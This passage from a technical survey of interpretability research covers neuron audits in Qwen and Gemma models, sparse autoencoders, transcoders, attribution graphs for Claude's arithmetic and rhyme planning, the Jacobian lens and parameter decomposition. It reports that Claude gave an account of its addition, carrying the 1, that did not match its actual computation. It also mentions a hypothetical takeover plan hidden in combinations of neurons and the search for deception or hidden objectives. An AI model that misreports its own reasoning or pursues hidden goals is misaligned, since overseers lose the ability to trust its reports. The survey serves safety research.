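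The new figure comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative activations, but neurons in the Qwen models have two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up":

activation = SiLU(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate largely determines whether the neuron is active. The up input multiplies the result and can have either sign. With a gate input of 3, an up input of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up input of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate input of −3, either up input gives an activation only about 0.3 in size. A strongly negative activation adds the neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream with their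 signs reversed, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

In the audit, another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The results would look less impressive if counted by neuron. If every neuron has two poles and 90% of poles have one main job, then 80% to 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

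The result also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations occur in stories of other voyages and in text about steam engines. It also had some apparently unrelated functions, but these were often cases where the next word was "boat". The audit tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Whether all this counts as one function is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says he included a number only because early reviewers felt lost without one.

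The published figures therefore count different things:

| Share | Network | Unit | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | The team's most generous measure |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron, random sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job |
| 99–100% | Retrained InceptionV1, last layer | Neuron | Easily interpretable |

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, made the same objection to comparing 1.7% with 90%. The second row, from Hindustan Times, is a better comparison because the model is the same. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% can't come from newer models having cleaner neurons, so it must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is a minor concern.

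Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay supports his complaint where Cammarata advises researchers to treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That may be a sensible way to study a network, but it lets a neuron more easily count as having "one main job". The audit is evidence that arbitrary mixtures of meanings are less common than researchers had thought, but the 90% figure could change a good deal under another auditor's rules.

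### Removing the weak activations

If neurons are clear only when strongly active, as some were in the toy models, it matters how much a model depends on their weaker activity. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 10 November 2026), tests this directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token.

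The experts selected for each token in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability of the correct token would typically fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This is fairly strong evidence that weak activations contribute little to average predictions, but it doesn't show that they are useless. An average can hide larger effects on particular tasks, and the paper also discusses restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive values that arise when the gate and up inputs are both negative.

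The researchers also used a more careful method to count a neuron's functions. Each time a neuron was active, they traced which earlier parts of the network had activated it and which later parts used its output. They then grouped similar traces into "modes", so two texts that look unrelated can share a mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

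Grouping by traces depends less on whether a person can think of a common theme, although someone still has to decide how similar two traces must be. The researchers also say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more cautious conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

A random mixture of neurons, like a single neuron, has texts that activate it most, and a capable language model might find a theme in those too. Tigges and colleagues therefore included such random directions as baselines. Neurons deserve special attention only if the same methods give clearly better results for them than for random directions.

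### Predicting when a neuron will be active

In the companion paper, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it in plain language. The researchers then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to replace the neurons' recorded activations.

In the simplest test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is an easy comparison because random text is rarely related to what a particular neuron responds to. If a neuron responded only to the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would still separate passages about the *Titanic* from most random passages.

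A description can also score highly and still produce many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a neuron is strongly active in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others. A description with 95% accuracy against random text may therefore be unreliable for finding a rare event.

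Simulation is a harder test. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers put these estimates into the network in place of the real values. Removing a neuron makes the network's predictions worse, and the estimates reversed 73% of the estimated maximum damage that could be reversed, so the share of the total damage could be lower. This test is more relevant to behaviour than a correlation would be because it measures whether the description captures what the network uses, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

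The agents' descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A mistaken description would be unlikely to lead to such texts, but an incomplete one might. A writer who knew only the Colorado neuron's main function could write a text that activated it very strongly without discovering its link to tornadoes.

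Together these tests go well beyond the 2023 attempt. They support the claim that short descriptions can predict much of what neurons do when strongly active, at least in this model. They give less support for treating a description as a guarantee of how a neuron will behave, since the rare exceptions might be the cases a safety researcher needs to know about.

### What a neuron adds

Very different texts can activate a neuron, but what it adds to the residual stream can vary only in size and sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it on 23 November 2026.

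One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes "John" when the model completes a fact about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its output has the single, simple function of contributing "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

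In this example, the gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its outgoing vector. Someone who interpreted the vector without checking the activation's sign would get the effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap used such evidence to answer three common objections to studying neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
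| The way a model represents a concept changes between layers | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Usually they are, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts |

The 1% figure is compatible with earlier reports that many neurons respond to unrelated texts. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated texts but would still pass this test because it adds only one concept. The figure also describes a sample of cases, so it doesn't measure what share of all neurons in language models are polysemantic.

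For the second finding, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and checked whether the effects stayed the same. The effects mostly did, which makes sense because all layers share the residual stream. If the meaning of a vector changed completely from one layer to the next, researchers would have to interpret each layer separately.

The third finding helps explain why the knowledge-neurons method did so badly at editing facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Each of those neurons could still be understood on its own, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Removing it completely would still require finding every route by which the model can recall it.

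### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Inneratom-ai is a pseudonym, and this was the account's first post on LessWrong, so the results need independent checks. The post measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

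The share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
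|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Looking through the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take almost 80 hours at one second per neuron. Explanations can therefore get longer as models grow, even if the share of neurons needed falls.

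The post also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, because Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert untouched, a group of neurons that is active for every token. When these neurons are counted too, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also seem more specific than they are because the router has already sorted the text. If the router sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there can seem highly specific because it rarely receives anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not test Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the effect there may be smaller.

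None of this directly tests Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. A large model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each one had a perfect description. The same account includes a plan for a separate labelling study of the 90% figure.

### From neurons to behaviour

Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving a model's whole prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace the circuits of MLP neurons that cause a behaviour. They found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. This removes one reason for avoiding neurons, but a short list of neurons is useful only if someone can also explain what they do together.

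How well this works probably varies between layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched seven models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, for neurons that represented any of more than 100 features. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context. In the early layers, the models represented many features through combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Cammarata also says that depth affects his percentages, so an average over a whole model could hide layers where single neurons remain hard to interpret.

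Even if individual neurons were readable, they would still interfere with one another, because a layer typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers with a description of every neuron would still have to decide which connections between neurons matter.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

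Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain as researchers identify more of them, because each explanation must fit with those around it, as in a crossword. He suggests that mapping a whole network might be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He also raises the idea, which he calls highly speculative, that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

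Nanda's main objection is that such a map wouldn't show what neurons do in combination. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and separate descriptions of the two neurons wouldn't reveal this. Even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may depend on many more than two neurons at once.

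## Explaining a model through a more readable copy

When a model's neurons are hard to interpret, researchers can train a second network that reproduces part of the model's computation using units that are easier to interpret. They study those units, then check their findings against the original model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x and rewrites it as a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from the list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature i is:

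f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where the vector e_i and the number b_i are learned. The second half, the decoder, has a learned direction d_i for every feature and adds the directions up, each scaled by its feature's activation:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where c is a learned constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and a larger λ trades more accuracy for fewer and weaker ones. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could keep the penalty low by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

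The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows why a penalty is necessary. Suppose the autoencoder has the five correct directions, each of length 1, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Using that feature alone gives a penalty of λ. The two neighbouring features, 72° to either side, could rebuild the same point, but each would need an activation of 1.618, for a total penalty of 3.24λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty gives the correct one a lower loss. The penalty also introduces a small error. If feature 1 is used alone with activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, slightly below the true value of 1.

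In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They had first tried to train models whose neurons were readable from the start, by allowing very few to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings, because a mixed neuron can give a lower next-token loss. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, and its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

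"Towards Monosemanticity" left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neurons' activations. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder studied most closely had 4,096 features, and the paper argues that the typical feature is interpretable.

Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

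The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers could check that the bridge was present when the bridge feature was strongly active. They found it harder to measure whether a feature is active every time its subject comes up, which matters to anyone who wants to use features as alarms.

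### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't explain how the model computed them. If researchers train one on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, the layer's nonlinear function still lies between the two sets of features, so the effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on what else is active.

A transcoder, like the one that replaced the tiny language model's MLP layer, avoids this because it predicts the layer's output directly from the layer's input. The nonlinearity is now inside the transcoder's features. Apart from attention and normalisation, only multiplication and addition connect one feature's output to the next feature's input. A researcher can therefore calculate the virtual weight between two features by taking the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder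 vector.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) · a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, and D_(k→ℓ) holds their decoder weights for layer ℓ. This makes explanations shorter. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features just activate more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in the first layer. The drawback is that the copy now has a different structure from the model. If the model really does build up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the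 copy hides it.

The researchers trained such transcoders for an experimental 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. They then replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with transcoder features. This copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, because it used only prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Even so, the copy disagrees with the original too often to replace it on its own.

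### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real MLP layer's, and fix the attention fractions and the normalisation at the values the original model computed. The corrected copy gives exactly the same outputs as the model on that prompt.

From it they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The strength of a connection is

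activation of the source × weight from source to target

where the weight covers every path between the two, including those through the fixed attention heads. If a feature with an activation of 2 has a weight of 0.6 to another feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. All the contributions together make up the input, so the graph accounts for it completely, though some of it may come from error terms.

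Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, most of which hardly matter. To find the important nodes, the researchers take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A and sum over paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If 60% of an output token's input comes from feature F, and half of F's input comes from feature G, then G gets a score of 0.3 for this path, plus its scores for any other paths. Removing the nodes and connections with little influence on the output usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

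A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers group features with similar roles by hand and label each group. For example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because the prompt was about an acronym and only the word's first letter mattered. The simple diagrams they publish therefore depend partly on human judgement.

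### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph splits into two main routes. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

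The model needs the intermediate "6 + 9" feature for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so the part that comes from the first number and the part that comes from the second simply add up. It follows that

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If a feature is active for both sums on the left, which equal 5, it must also be active for at least one of the sums on the right, which equal 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers. The modulo 113 network faced a similar obstacle, because a weighted sum can't multiply its inputs.

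To test the graph, the researchers changed activations in the original model, setting each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Doing this to the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route and left the approximate route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two routes are well supported, but the graph doesn't predict exact answers reliably.

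The "6 + 9" feature also turned up in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

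The graph is also only one possible description. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which is consistent with the Clock method. The transcoder features may be a coarser account of the same computation.

### Planning a rhyme

In the second case, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the second line, through features for comparisons.

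When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at different positions, but it changed the final word only at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green" made the second line end in that word 70% of the time, and the rest of the line usually changed to fit. One poem's second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

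This is strong evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, because the interventions changed the model's own text, not just the copy's features. How often this happens is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have had a feature for the word.

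### What the graphs leave out

These cases are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one cause of failure. They contribute to other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one case, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for harmful software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

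Because the attention fractions are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the graph shows only that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head and which researchers could already explain in 2021. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and added the results to the graphs.

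Even a graph with few error terms describes the copy, which may reach the same outputs as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The copy and the model responded similarly one layer after such changes, but their responses diverged over further layers. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this risk by splitting the model's own weights instead of training a copy.

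### Which features are the right ones?

Critics of these methods also question the features themselves. A larger dictionary tends to split a general feature into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion", for instance, because the "lion" feature already covers the initial letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "begins with L" and "lion" are at right angles and both have a value of 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 2λ, but one feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The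 general feature then has exceptions that its label doesn't mention.

Grouping features by hand is a partial remedy but takes a lot of work. Several researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at different levels of one dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues expect some hierarchy of this kind to be necessary.

The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, regardless of order, and counted a match only if the encoder and decoder vectors each had a similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction). For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, only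 30% of the features matched. For a much smaller model 42% matched, and with nine dictionaries about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single dictionary lacks interpretable features that another would contain. The size of the effect depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the penalty described above had more features in common than those of a newer type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier researchers found over 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries of the older type. Agreement also rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries.

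Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The "rabbit" result still holds, because the researchers tested those features in the model itself. This limitation matters much more for anyone who searches a dictionary for deception and finds nothing, because another run might have produced the missing feature.

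### Simpler alternatives

The extra effort is worthwhile only if a dictionary does better than simpler methods, the most obvious of which is to use the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did clearly better than neurons on all their measures, including how interpretable the units were. Arora and colleagues got a more favourable result for neurons, perhaps partly because they used a tracing method developed for neurons, while Ameisen's team discarded every neuron below a certain activation.

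The simplest alternative for detecting something specific, such as harmful requests, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. It learns directly from the activations, including the part that an autoencoder fails to rebuild, and doesn't need a dictionary that contains the right feature. One reply is that autoencoders are meant for a different job. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Auditing a model for a hidden objective is that kind of discovery, because the auditor has no labelled examples of what to look for.

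### Autoencoders for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) reported the most awkward result for the field in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

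A language model described each feature, much as GPT-4 had described GPT-2 XL's neurons. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that later layers can preserve a recognisable trace of each token, because even a random network starts the same token from the same vector each time. An autoencoder can turn that trace into a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found that this did distinguish the trained model from the random versions. Features in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as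 one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random versions mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. But a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Interventions that change a model's arithmetic or rhymes are better evidence, because a random network can't do arithmetic or rhyme. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network for comparison.

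### Reading without a copy

Research groups outside Anthropic also use attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software the company released that May for making the graphs on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups.

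Anthropic's most prominent interpretability study of 2026 takes a different approach, however. In July, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It doesn't train a second network. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change to the residual stream h_ℓ would change the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

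J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. If the stream at some layer points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is more likely to output "spider" at some point, though not necessarily as the next token.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

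The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens at the start of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The planned word again influenced the word before it, this time in a newer model and without a transcoder.

The lens can read only a small part of the activations, never more than 10% of their variance, but that part matters a great deal for some tasks. The researchers took vectors that represented hidden intermediate steps and split each into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, did so in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from reaching the readable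 part in later layers.

Other tasks hardly depended on it. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available for conscious thought and speech when the brain shares it with many separate processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the study doesn't settle the question.

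The lens can explain less of a model than a dictionary can. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that few autoencoder features align with the lens's directions. The remaining features mostly track grammar and similar routine processing, so a researcher who wants to know how Claude kept writing in Spanish would still need another method.

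## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition works directly on a model's weights. This reduces the risk of studying a copy, such as a transcoder, that reaches the same outputs by a different computation. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and looks for a sum in which the model needs only a few of them to process any one input. The model's neurons, attention heads and nonlinear functions stay the same, so any selection of these matrices adds up to weights the model could have had.

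### Two mechanisms in four weights

The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, written u vᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is u_i × v_j. For an input x, it outputs (v · x) u, so v determines which inputs the part responds to, and the output is always a multiple of u.

Here is a matrix W with four weights, made of two such pieces:

| | Reads (v) | Writes (u) | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
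| Mechanism A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Mechanism B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| W = A + B | | | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |

The bottom-left weight of W is 0 because A contributes 1 and B contributes −1. Someone who looked only at that weight would see no connection, although both mechanisms use it.

For the input (1, 1), A outputs 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) and B outputs (0, 0), because v · x = 1 − 1 = 0. A alone therefore gives the same output as W. For the input (1, −1), B alone gives W's output, (2, −2).

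W also splits into its two columns, one with the weights 3 and 0 and the other with 1 and 2. Each column is a rank-one piece and the two add up to W, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) would then each need both pieces. If the network only received (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the better split. So the mechanisms depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

A decomposition can cheat if it only has to use few pieces. The input (1, 0) needs both A and B, whose outputs (2, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (3, 0). Suppose someone adds a piece C that outputs (3, 0) for this input, and a piece D that is exactly −C, so that all four pieces still sum to W. They then label C as the only piece that (1, 0) needs:

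| Pieces kept | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| C alone | (3, 0) |
| All four | (3, 0) |
| C and A | (5, 1) |
| C, A and B | (6, 0) |

The first two rows are correct, so a test that removes all the "unneeded" pieces together would not detect the problem, which appears in the last two rows. Researchers therefore require that removing any mix of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

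### The losses

Training has to find the pieces and also learn which inputs need them. A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece c an importance g_c, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The model then runs with altered weights:

W′ = Σ_c m_c · u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

Here r_c is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Three losses express the requirements:

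| Requirement | Loss |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | Average of (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)² over all weights |
| Unneeded pieces don't affect the output | D(output with W, output with W′) |
| Each input needs few pieces | Σ_c g_c^p, with p above 0 |

For language models, D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when they are identical. Without the last loss, the importance network could label every piece as necessary, and the output would always be right.

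### From toy networks to transformers

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. In their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component was a full set of weights as large as the model rather than a rank-one piece, so 100 components took 100 times the model's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered and kept a fixed number of them.

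Both choices caused problems. Gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were removed, and nobody knows in advance how many components a real model should need for a given input. Even in toy networks, the method found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, and the fixed number with learned importances. The method draws each r_c at random at every training step, so every combination of removals has some chance of being tested.

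They tried the new method on the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. It could use up to 20 pieces but used five, one for each feature's direction, and left the others close to zero. The pieces had almost the right lengths, whereas those from the older method were about 10% too short. They then inserted an extra matrix that passes the two dimensions on unchanged. The new method correctly split this matrix into two pieces, but the older method failed.

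Another toy network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The new method divided the incoming weights into 100 pieces, one for each function. It treated the outgoing weights as a single mechanism, made of 50 pieces that are active together. The older method had divided the outgoing weights into 100 components. The researchers attribute this error to a poor choice of the number of active components.

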